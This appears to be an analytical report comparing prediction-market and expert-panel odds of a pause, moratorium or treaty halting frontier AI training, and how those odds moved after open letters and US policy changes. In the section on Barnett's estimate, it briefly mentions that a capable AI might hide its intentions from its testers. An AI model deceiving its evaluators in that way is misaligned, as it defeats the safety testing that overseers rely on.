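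In the model, there are only two states, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers, but governments act on their own estimates of the danger. If those estimates are much lower, the case for a pause weakens. Anthony Aguirre, the co-founder of Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, is a co-author of the paper.

In the model, both states may be willing to stop together even if neither would stop alone. A forecaster who believed this could give an American ban and an international moratorium almost the same probability, because the ban would come only as part of the moratorium.

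### The odds side by side

The yearly rates are approximate. The table leaves out the data-centre contracts and those about public access to models, because neither kind concerns training.

| Question and site | Date | Probability | Forecasters or money | Deadline | Yearly rate | Would a Yes halt frontier training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety statute or executive order (41193), Metaculus | July 2026 | 21% | 820 forecasters | End of 2026 | 0.5 | Very unlikely |
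| AI safety bill, ClearMarket's record of Polymarket | 3 June 2026 | 9% | $99,000 | End of 2026 | 0.16 | Only if it limits training strictly |
| US veto over frontier deployment, Metaculus | June 2025 | 10% | 18 forecasters | End of 2027 | 0.04 | No |
| US bans AI research, Manifold | April 2025 | 20% | 97 traders | End of 2037 | 0.02 | Probably, at least in the US |
| US restricts computing capacity, Metaculus | June 2026 | 39.9% | 106 forecasters | End of 2049 | 0.02 | Depends on the cap |
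| US-China agreement to limit frontier AI, Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% | 144 forecasters | End of 2028 | 0.04 | Depends on the limit |
| US-China agreement over extinction risk, Manifold | March 2026 | 6% | 10 traders | End of 2026 | 0.08 | Depends on the restriction |
| US and China party to an AI treaty, Metaculus | August 2025 | 16% | 22 forecasters | End of 2029 | 0.04 | Not if it only monitors |
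| The same treaty question, Metaculus | August 2025 | 25% | 22 forecasters | End of 2034 | 0.03 | Not if it only monitors |
| International moratorium, Manifold | March 2026 | 23% | 9 traders, 3,300 mana | End of 2033 | 0.03 | Yes, above the threshold |

### Do the odds fit together?

A strict international moratorium should not be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Some of these forecasts are inconsistent with this, or are consistent with it only under implausible assumptions.

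The clearest conflict is between two Manifold prices: 23% for an enforced moratorium on frontier training, and only 20% for an American ban on some AI development, even though the ban question allows four more years. If the United States joined such a moratorium, it would presumably have to make some AI development illegal throughout the country, which would satisfy the ban question.

The two prices conflict but do not quite contradict each other. They are 11 months apart and come from mostly different traders, who may have become more hopeful about a moratorium over that time. A coalition could in principle impose a moratorium without the United States, and the US government might enforce one by controlling chips without banning any kind of AI. But these cases seem too unlikely to explain why the ban had the lower price, even though it could also happen without any foreign agreement.

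If both prices had been available at once, a trader could have profited from the difference. Buying No on the moratorium for 77 mana and Yes on the ban for 20 would cost 97 mana and pay at least 100, as long as any moratorium came with a ban. But traders would have to tie up their mana until at least 2034 for a profit of about 3%, so they have little reason to remove the inconsistency.

The moratorium price also looks too high compared with Metaculus's treaty forecast, which was 16% before 2030 and 25% before 2035. Assuming a constant rate between those dates, the treaty forecast would be about 23% by Manifold's deadline, the same as the moratorium price. Equal odds would make sense only if nearly every treaty that controlled or monitored AI development also imposed a strict, enforced moratorium, or if governments were quite likely to impose one without a treaty. Coordinated national policies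 or a coalition that excludes China could satisfy the Manifold question, but an agreement to monitor training still seems much easier to reach than an agreement to stop it.

Metaculus's US-China forecast leads to a similar result. Its yearly rate of about 0.04 would give a 25% chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI between March 2026 and the end of 2033. If half of such agreements met Manifold's conditions, the chance of the moratorium would be about 12%. It could be higher if the yearly rate rises as diplomats get more time or models become more alarming, or if the United States and its allies act without China.

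Manifold's market had a pool of about 10,000 mana. If that meant 10,000 shares each of Yes and No at a price of 23%, a trader who thought the probability was 12% would have had to spend about 8,300 mana to lower the price to that level, over eight times what Manifold gives a new user. The trader could expect to gain about 460 mana, or less than 6%, over nearly eight years. Kendiukhov, who created the question, acknowledged in *AI Doom Markets* that many of his markets are not liquid.

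One Manifold market gives some support to a higher figure. In September 2025, the 28 traders in *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* gave 17% to an "effective international moratorium". If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving until 2035, this implies at least a 15% chance of such a moratorium, because one could also occur without being the main reason for survival. But the market's premise is that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, which probably attracts traders who already think a moratorium is necessary.

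The treaty forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. A country can sign a treaty without ratifying it, so the United States and China are at least as likely to sign one as to become parties to it. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only signatures, and in January 2025 its 19 forecasters gave odds of 35% before 2030, 59% before 2035 and 71% before 2040. Three months earlier, the forecasts for becoming parties had been 20%, 30% and 37%, according to Metaculus, and they had changed little six months later.

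Those figures pass the test, but they imply that by each deadline, both countries would be parties to only about half of the treaties signed. That is plausible for 2030, because ratification takes time and the US Senate could refuse. By 2040, however, countries would have had years to ratify most of the treaties they had signed, so the gap should have narrowed, but it hardly did. Most likely, two small groups of forecasters disagreed about whether there would be a treaty at all. Depending on which question they saw, a reader could have put the odds of what looks like the same event at either 20% or 35%.

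## Estimates from expert panels, superforecasters and named individuals

Expert panels and individual forecasters have rarely estimated the chance of a halt itself. In 2023, participants in a small workshop gave a 15% chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027. In 2026, a much larger panel gave a 50% chance that a major government would restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. People who study AI forecasting have given two estimates of the chance of a long slowdown, 5% to 20% and 10% to 50%. Other forecasts include the chance of a halt only implicitly, in predictions of other things, such as the year in which AGI will arrive.

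### The 2023 workshop

A few weeks after the pause letter, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 people for two days to forecast AI policy. Aldred (2023) describes the method in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030 and asked specialists which developments would push the world towards each. They then wrote questions about American policies and agreements between labs that might affect the twenty or so most important developments. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster from Metaculus answered the questions. The published figures are medians of only five or six forecasts on average, and Aldred warns that they have "low to moderate resilience".

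In one of the scenarios, "The Pause Perdures", laws and institutions enforce a lasting halt, and no AI system in 2030 is much more capable than GPT-4. The participants' version begins with terrorists using a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The United States then leads negotiations for a treaty that bans training runs above about 10²⁸ operations, and China complies to keep its access to AI chips. The published results include no probability for this scenario, but the participants gave low odds to the policies that might lead to it.

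| Event | Median forecast, spring 2023 | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on computing capacity | 15% | 2027 | None in the US by June 2026 |
| Required reporting of large training runs | 15% | 2026 | In force in the US from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Firmware updates that track how chips are used | 7% | 2028 | Deadline still to come |
| US-China treaty on mutual transparency over large training runs | 16% | 2030 | Deadline still to come |
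| Joint statement by three of the largest labs committing to constrain development or deployment | 50% | 2027 | A similar Metaculus question with a 2025 deadline ended as No |

The reporting requirement came within six months, when President Biden ordered developers in October 2023 to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. On a plain reading, an event with a 15% forecast had happened more than two years before its deadline. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. One surprise is little evidence of the participants' skill, but it shows that an executive order can be issued much faster than a statute can be passed, and that the next president can easily revoke it.

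The forecast on computing capacity has done better so far, since the United States had imposed no such restrictions by June 2026. The workshop's 15% implies a yearly rate of about 0.04, close to the rates in later forecasts of government limits on AI. The 7% estimate for firmware (software built into the chips) is lower, although governments would probably want something like that firmware to enforce a limit on training.

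The workshop's 50% forecast for a joint statement was far above Metaculus's 10% from mid-2025. The workshop's question had a deadline one year later than Metaculus's and also counted a promise to constrain deployment, but 50% still looks high.

Participants also thought that limits on computing capacity might slightly increase the number of leading labs, because the top labs could no longer pull ahead by using more computation. They gave a 68% chance of more than ten actors at the forefront in 2030 with limits and 51% without. The increase may partly result from how the forefront is defined. In a related question, the workshop counted an actor as being at the forefront if its training run used at least a tenth of the computation in the leading run. If the leader uses 10²⁸ operations, a rival needs 10²⁷ to qualify. If a law caps every run at 10²⁶, the rival needs only 10²⁵, which many more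 companies can afford. A larger group of leaders might race harder, but the participants who discussed this agreed that the limits would probably slow progress by enough to outweigh that.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with another of the workshop's forecasts. Participants expected about four actors at the forefront when the first transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution) arrived, with an upper quartile of seven. If the quartile describes their uncertainty, they saw at most a 25% chance of more than ten actors. The forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since the two questions refer to different dates and different people may have answered them, but the mismatch does suggest that a different group of five or six people could have produced quite different medians.

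A forecast about warning shots has a similar problem. Participants gave US limits on training computation a 30% chance by 2025 if a "moderate AI catastrophe" happened first, and 10% if it didn't. A moderate catastrophe only had to be a disaster, or several within 30 days, that led a head of state or senior minister of one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%, which implies about 33% by the start of 2025 if the rate is steady. The overall chance of limits by 2025 would be 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 10%, or about 17%. That is higher than the 15% they gave for 2027, although the same policy should be at least as likely by the later date. The tripling from 10% to 30% is probably more informative than either figure, since participants repeatedly argued that an alarming incident could win support for policies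 that had seemed too extreme.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs much larger exercises. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part in the tournament between June and October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term risks, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions that settled by mid-2025.

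Some of the tournament's AI forecasts show how the possibility of a halt can affect answers to questions that don't mention one. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the participants' forecasts with default values from Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends. Superforecasters expected spending on training to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year and experts by 5.7% to 19.5%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91.4%. Over six years, annual growth of 11% would not quite double spending, while 91.4% would multiply it by about 49. The superforecasters also expected algorithms to improve more slowly, with efficiency rising by a factor of roughly 1.2 to 1.6 a year, against Epoch's 1.6 to 4.5.

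These forecasts don't show that the participants expected a halt. A halt would slow both kinds of growth, so a forecaster who expected one would give lower figures, but so would one who expected investors to lose interest or who had underestimated how fast spending was already growing.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its members repeatedly over three years, according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel includes AI experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The ninth round, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, included a question about binding government action. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system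 on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

If those deadlines fall at the start of each year, all three imply a yearly rate of 0.18 or 0.19. That is more than four times the rate in Metaculus's forecast of a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI. The difference is unsurprising because any one of the three governments could restrict a release alone, without stopping any training.

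Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

The panellists' reasons are more relevant to a halt than their median forecast is. Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, and the powers that the EU would gain under its AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology, not whether a company may publish it. By that reasoning, the company pauses of 2026 would make a moratorium less likely by reducing the pressure on governments to impose one.

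### A halt inside an AGI forecast

The panel's eighth round, in April and May 2026, covered AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

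A median expert who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 can't consistently give more than a 20% chance to a halt that prevents it for the rest of the century. Their probability of such a halt must be well below 20% unless they see almost no chance that AGI will fail to arrive for other reasons, such as technical failure, a global catastrophe or costs too high to meet the definition.

Shorter halts are harder to detect. Suppose an expert's dates without a halt were the ones in the survey, with a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Now add a 10% chance of a halt that lasts beyond those dates. The new median is the year t at which

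0.90 × P(AGI by t if there is no halt) = 0.50

so the probability without a halt has to reach 55.6%. Drawing a straight line between the survey's two dates puts that at about 2053. A one-in-ten chance of a very long halt would therefore delay the median by only three years, which happens to be the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. The two groups might disagree about a halt, or they might disagree about technology and think a halt equally unlikely. The panel was also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, which might help to separate these explanations, but the published highlights don't include the answers.

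Good Judgment, Samotsvety and Sentinel, three professional groups that use experienced forecasters, have no readily available estimate of the chance of a halt. In January 2023 Samotsvety put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, but the other 69% could include halts as well as slow technical progress, so the forecast doesn't show how likely a halt is.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. The authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5% to 20%, according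 to a summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

Under the agreement described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find about 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers worked on making more powerful systems safe.

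Plan A is therefore a cap on frontier training for some years before it becomes a halt. An agreement "like" Plan A might collapse before the final stop, or might never include one. The estimate has no deadline, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate. It is broadly compatible with Metaculus's 9% for a US-China agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029, since Plan A is stricter but could begin later. The range may not be final. In an interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo discussed why he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

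Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to Plan A, says in *Against SURA* (2026) that until about 2023, people working on AI safety generally thought a global pause had little chance. They became more hopeful as the public began to understand the implications of ChatGPT. Alexander thinks this was right at the time, but that some of them now rely too heavily on a pause and neglect what companies should do if governments never agree to one.

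### Barnett's 10% to 50%

The researcher Matthew Barnett gave the widest range. In 2023, he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions on advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years compared with a world without regulation. The restrictions would need to have no fixed, predictable end date, but they would not have to last forever.

Barnett described three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could extend a pause meant to be short, as Germany did when its three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that nobody could develop it in practice. His example was nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990.

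The second route is the core of his argument. If governments required companies to prove that a new system was safe before lifting a pause, he doubted that anyone could do so within decades, because a capable AI might hide its intentions from its testers. Lifting the pause would also become more frightening with time, because chips would keep improving and developers could make a sudden leap in capabilities as soon as they were free to train again. Governments might prefer to renew the pause at each review.

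Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, but a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to the treaty of 1963. Barnett's examples show that temporary moratoria can become permanent, but the examples are too few and too varied to show how often this happens.

Barnett also argued that a long pause would be extremely hard to maintain, because any country that broke it could become enormously rich, much as a tax haven gains by undercutting its neighbours. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that pace, a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000% would lose its effect in seven to ten years, even without better algorithms. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades might require a global police state, and he opposed an indefinite pause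 partly for that reason.

One commenter objected to Barnett's warning, saying that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely because people and states would almost certainly rather resume AI development than accept it. This objection also affects Barnett's probability. If a very long pause needs a police state and nobody would accept one, the pause will probably end. His condition of a ten-year delay is easier to meet, since governments might keep up restrictions for that long without such extreme measures.

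Another commenter wanted strict, indefinite rules that would still allow specific systems once experts judged them safe, and compared this to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory research. Barnett replied that a moratorium normally means not building the technology until the moratorium ends. If the commenter's version is more politically realistic, long-lasting restrictions become more likely, but they might not halt all frontier training. Neither commenter gave their own probability.

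Barnett's estimate would be almost impossible to settle, because nobody can observe when advanced AI would have spread without the restrictions. It also has no deadline, so it doesn't conflict with a 23% price for a moratorium before 2034. If long restrictions with no end date have at least a 10% chance, the chance of restrictions of any length must be higher, because governments might also impose a pause and lift it after a year.

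### Forecasts that assume no halt

Many forecasts of AI progress are conditional, meaning that they apply only if something else does or doesn't happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from politics. An ordinary question is whether the Democrats will win the next election, while a conditional one is how a Democratic win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Someone can answer the second question without a view on the first.

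In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The post gives no odds of such a slowdown, but it calls for one, in the form of an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

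To get an ordinary forecast, a reader has to add the chance of a halt. If H is a halt and A is the arrival of such an AI in 2027, then

P(A) = P(H) × P(A if H) + (1 − P(H)) × P(A if no H).

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 60% chance without a halt and 10% with one. If the chance of a halt is 5%, the overall forecast for A is 57.5%. If the chance of a halt is 40%, the overall forecast falls to 40%. The forecast conditional on no halt is 60% in both cases.

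If the forecaster also published an overall figure of 50% alongside the two conditional ones, the implied chance of a halt would be (60 − 50) / (60 − 10), or 20%. A panel could use this to check whether its members' views on a halt are consistent with their other forecasts.

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts almost allow such a check. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 0.08% chance by 2030 of an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity if progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives an overall figure of 0.3%. If slow and rapid progress are treated as the only possibilities, the formula gives rapid progress a weight of about 24%. The corresponding figures for 2050 are 1%, 5% and 2%, which give a weight of 25%. These weights are only a rough illustration, because the survey's medians need not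 combine neatly and progress could fall between the two extremes. The remaining weight can't be read as the chance of a halt, since AI might progress slowly for purely technical reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the results of an earlier, more direct attempt to measure the odds of these scenarios. Panellists had forecast how the panel would later judge the pace of progress, but the institute reported their answers as probabilities of each scenario, as the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid, would answer 25% for rapid progress. The institute corrected its report.

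Some conditional questions also ask about the consequences of an event, and people can easily mistake the answers for predictions that the event will happen. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*). More than 70% of them thought a binding international treaty or a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, according to CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. An expert could agree with that and still give a treaty only a 1% chance.

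If a substantial slowdown began in early 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appeared, the forecast by Lifland and colleagues would be neither right nor wrong, because it assumes no such slowdown. They published it after OpenAI's September halt had ended, so they presumably don't count a stop of about a month at one company as substantial. Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining 20 days later. It is unclear whether that counts, because the condition doesn't specify a length or number of companies.

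## How the odds moved after open letters and policy changes

No open letter, public statement or change in US policy clearly raised the odds of a halt, judging by the few recorded odds that survive. Most questions about a halt opened after the 2023 letter, and dated odds from both before and after are not readily available for any of the 2026 appeals to slow AI development. Where the odds on a question were recorded twice, its approaching deadline often explains most of the change.

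### Subtracting the passage of time

The odds of a halt by a fixed date should fall even without news, because each week without a halt leaves less time for one. To measure the reaction to an open letter or policy change, an analyst needs a question with fixed rules and its odds from just before and just after the event. The analyst then estimates how far the odds should have fallen anyway and treats only the rest of the change as a possible reaction.

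With the constant yearly rate used earlier, the expected second reading is

p₂ = 1 − (1 − p₁)^(T₂/T₁)

where p₁ is the first reading, and T₁ and T₂ are the times left at the first and second readings.

On Metaculus question 21270, about whether a leading company would pause its large training runs before 2026, the forecast fell from 5% around 20 October 2024, with 438 days left, to 2.5% around 30 June 2025, with 185 days left. If the daily chance of a pause had stayed constant, the forecast would have fallen to 1 − 0.95^(185/438), or 2.1%. The actual forecast was 0.4 percentage points higher, so the passing of time explains the whole fall.

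That difference of 0.4 is too small to mean much. If Metaculus rounded the first reading to 5%, the unrounded forecast could have been anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%, which would put the expected figure between 1.9% and 2.4%. The eight months also included a US presidential election and a change of administration, so even a large difference would have had several possible causes. An unchanged forecast can also reflect a real change in forecasters' views, because the same probability then covers a shorter period. If the forecast had still been 5% at the end of June, the implied yearly rate would have risen from about 0.04 to 0.10.

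The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the method. Someone who expected a pause only in the second half of 2025, once models were more capable, had no reason to lower a 5% forecast by June just because time had passed. If most forecasters thought that way, the fall to 2.5% meant they had come to think a pause was less likely.

The table applies the formula to each usable pair of readings. The last column is the actual second reading minus the expected one, in percentage points.

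| Question and site | First reading | Expected from time alone | Second reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21270, Metaculus | 5%, October 2024 | 2.1% | 2.5%, June 2025 | +0.4 |
| Copy of 21270, Manifold | 12%, by December 2024 | About 10% | 4%, February 2025 | About −6 |
| US and China party to an AI treaty before 2030, Metaculus | 20%, October 2024 | 17% | 19%, July 2025 | About +2 |
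| 21270, Metaculus | 2.5%, June 2025 | 1.1% | 0.1%, about 10 October 2025 | −1.0 |
| 21270, Metaculus | 0.1%, about 10 October 2025 | 0.1%, the lowest possible | 0.1%, 2 November 2025 | 0 |
| Joint statement by three labs, Metaculus | 10%, June 2025 | 3.7% | 2.8%, about 26 October 2025 | −0.9 |
| Joint statement by three labs, Metaculus | 2.8%, about 26 October 2025 | 2.5% | 0.5%, 2 November 2025 | −2.0 |
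| Chief executive pledges limits on AI autonomy before 2027, Metaculus | 22%, October 2025 | 9% | 10%, July 2026 | About +1 |
| US enacts AI safety bill in 2026, Polymarket | 30%, 16 May 2026 | 28% | 9%, 3 June 2026 | −19 |

### The March 2023 letter

The letter calling for a six-month pause is dated 22 March, but Stein-Perlman shared it on a discussion forum on 29 March (*FLI open letter*, 2023). Some forecasters may not have heard of it until then, so odds recorded in the week between could count as either before or after the letter.

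Manifold's market on whether OpenAI or DeepMind would announce a slowdown by June 2023 must have opened in 2022, before the letter, because an early comment refers to 2023 as "next year". The archived page has the comments and the final No but no dated prices, so it doesn't show how the odds moved. The letter could have lowered them, since one trader thought OpenAI's silence about it made a slowdown less likely.

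The main Metaculus questions opened after the letter. The one on a joint statement by three labs opened on 17 May 2023, question 18736 on 30 September, and question 21270 on 1 March 2024. The background text of Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions* begins with the letter, which prompted the market. Traders bet about 22,000 mana in that market, but there are no odds from before the letter to compare with theirs.

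A Manifold forecast about AI did drop a few weeks after the letter, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. Astral Codex Ten linked the drop to his statement and added that forecasters apparently did not expect a long break. Altman was describing his own company's plans, whereas most of the people who signed the letter had no say over any company's training.

### The October 2025 statement

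The odds on Metaculus question 21270 apparently didn't change after the Future of Life Institute published its call for a ban on developing superintelligence on 22 October 2025. An early reading of 0.1%, from 129 forecasters, appears beside the earlier question by jleibowich and will_aldred. That page probably predates the call, since its newest headlines are from 10 October. By 2 November, the question had 133 forecasters and the odds were still 0.1%.

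We can learn very little about the statement from this. The figure was already at Metaculus's minimum, so it could not have fallen. For it to rise substantially, about 12 of the 133 forecasters would have had to submit new forecasts, and only four people had joined. The statement also asked for a prohibition, while the question was about companies announcing a pause in the ten weeks left before the deadline. So a forecaster could have expected the campaign to succeed eventually and still left the forecast at the minimum.

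The odds on this question had already fallen from 2.5% to 0.1%, and the passage of time explains only part of that drop. Expired forecasts may explain some of the rest, because those standing on 30 June would have lapsed by 5 September unless the forecasters renewed them.

The joint-statement question is a little more informative because its forecast was not yet at the minimum. On 26 October, four days after the superintelligence statement, the forecast was about 2.8%, not far below the 3.7% expected from the passage of time alone. It then fell by 2.3 points in the week to 2 November, two points more than the passage of time would explain. If the statement affected forecasters at all, it seems to have made them less hopeful about the labs. But forecasts on this question expired after about 96 days by default, so the expiry of some summer forecasts could have had the same effect.

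Of the two readings of the odds on a chief executive's pledge to limit AI autonomy, one also came before the statement and one after, but they were nine months apart, with other news in between.

A question about a government ban on superintelligence would have been a much better test, but no such question has readily available, dated odds from both before and after the statement. A Metaculus question on whether the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030 stood at 5% in June 2026, with 110 forecasters. Without a reading from before October 2025, that figure can't show whether the statement made any difference.

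### Changes in US policy

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Manifold's copy of question 21270 fell from 12% in December to 4% by 23 February. The passage of time explains only about two of those eight points, so the drop looks at first like a strong reaction to the new administration.

The original Metaculus question makes that unlikely, because its odds fell no faster than the passage of time alone would explain, even over a longer period that included the inauguration. One or two people correcting an overpriced Manifold market could have caused the whole drop.

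Forecasts of an AI treaty are a better test, because a president can influence a treaty more directly than a company's decision to pause. In July 2025, Metaculus's forecasts that the United States and China would both join one before 2030, 2035 or 2040 were two to four points higher than the passage of time since October 2024 would predict. The forecasters therefore thought a treaty was slightly more likely after six months of the new administration than before the election, allowing for the time that had passed. In August they lowered the 2030 forecast by three points and the 2035 forecast by five, much faster than the passage of time can explain. But there were only 22 forecasters, so new forecasts from about five of them are enough to move the median substantially.

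The earliest readily available dated prices for Kalshi's contract on a pause by a major AI company are from June 2026. The contract should have been the best record of how the odds moved, because it opened a month before the inauguration and was still trading when the superintelligence statement came out. Longterm Wiki has a copy of the contract's page from February 2026, but its chart has a time axis and a scale running to 40%, with no legible prices.

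Polymarket's contract on a federal AI safety bill had the largest unexplained movement in the table, falling 21 points in less than three weeks in 2026. The passage of time explains only two of those points. It is unclear what news, if any, caused the rest, and very little trading was enough to move the price.

The Metaculus question on an AI safety statute or executive order had far more participants, but no forecast from before July is readily available. Metaculus labels the "watered down" executive order and the request to OpenAI only as lowering or raising the odds, so the page doesn't show how much either one moved the forecast, if at all.

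### The 2026 appeals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because the signers worked in the industry, the letter contained more information about the companies than an appeal from outside critics would have. But the last known price of Kalshi's pause contract is from seven weeks before the letter, and OpenAI announced its own pause three weeks after it. Even two prices a month apart would have mixed the letter's effect with that of the pause.

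Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay arguing that the industry was moving faster than its people could safely manage. Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The next day a reporter asked Trump about it. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising the subject and said they were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to *Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and Dario Amodei All Asked to Be Slowed* (Hopkins, 2026). *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reported on 14 September that Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had replied that the companies did not need Washington's permission to slow down.

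These replies should have affected the halt questions differently. Trump's answer was a reason to lower the odds of a federal moratorium, since the president would have to sign a bill or issue an order. A forecaster could reasonably have raised the odds of a voluntary pause the same weekend, because three leading executives supported one and Sacks's reply posed no obstacle to it.

The only dated price from the following weeks is from 10 October, when Polymarket odds of Anthropic pausing training that month were 40%. 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the scenario had been "considered fringe just months ago", but it gave no earlier price. By then OpenAI had also announced its wide September halt, so any rise since August could not be attributed to the essay alone. If Polymarket had offered the same contract each month, an analyst could have compared the September and October prices with three weeks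 left in each month, without adjusting for the time remaining.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the government could use its power to block training to order a halt. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

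No forecast from after the proposal is readily available. Questions about 2026 would have been poor measures of its effect anyway, because Congress had only about a month left to act. Manifold's question on whether the United States will ban some AI research by the end of 2037 is a better measure. At its last known probability of 20%, the approaching deadline alone would lower the forecast by only about 0.03 percentage points a week, so almost any movement would reflect a change of opinion or noise.

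### Three explanations for small movements

An open letter may be weak evidence about what governments or companies will do. Suppose a forecaster gives a halt a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19. If a letter is twice as likely to appear in a world heading for a halt as in one that is not, the odds become 2 to 19 and the forecast rises to 9.5%. If campaigners would write the letter almost regardless, so that it is only 1.1 times as likely, the forecast rises to 5.5%. The median of about 80 forecasts could easily fail to show a change that small.

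The larger movements fit this explanation fairly well. A forecast dropped when Altman described OpenAI's plans, and traders sharply raised the odds of a data-centre moratorium in the spring of 2026, while legislators were voting on bills. The explanation fits the 2026 appeals less well, because although outside critics were always likely to ask for a pause, few people expect executives to ask for limits on a race in which they have so much money at stake.

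The second explanation is thin trading, for which there is direct evidence. Kalshi's pause contract hardly traded in June 2026, yet its price rose three points in the five days between the readings on ClearMarket and Solflare, with no obvious news to explain it. A two-point reaction would not have stood out from movements of that size. But thin trading should make prices erratic as well as slow to react, since one person can move them. It can explain why an appeal had no visible effect on the price, but not why forecasters as a group would have ignored it.

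Finally, forecasters may have expected the appeals, in which case the odds already included most of their effect. Suppose a halt has a 6% chance if an appeal appears and a 4% chance if it doesn't. If forecasters think the appeal has a 10% chance of appearing, their forecast is 4.2% and should rise by 1.8 points when the appeal is published. If they think it has a 90% chance, their forecast is already 5.8% and should rise by only 0.2 points.

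The best evidence that traders can anticipate a public appeal comes from May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety was preparing a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes how a user opened a market ten days before publication on whether another prominent letter or statement would appear by the end of the month. Traders quickly pushed the price from 50% to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the statement began to buy. The early jumps came from bets of around 300 mana, or about $3, and a few insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so that they could keep buying at low prices.

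On the morning of publication, one signatory raised the price from 59% to 92%, 24 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter. Anyone who dated the news from that announcement would have recorded 92% as the price before the news.

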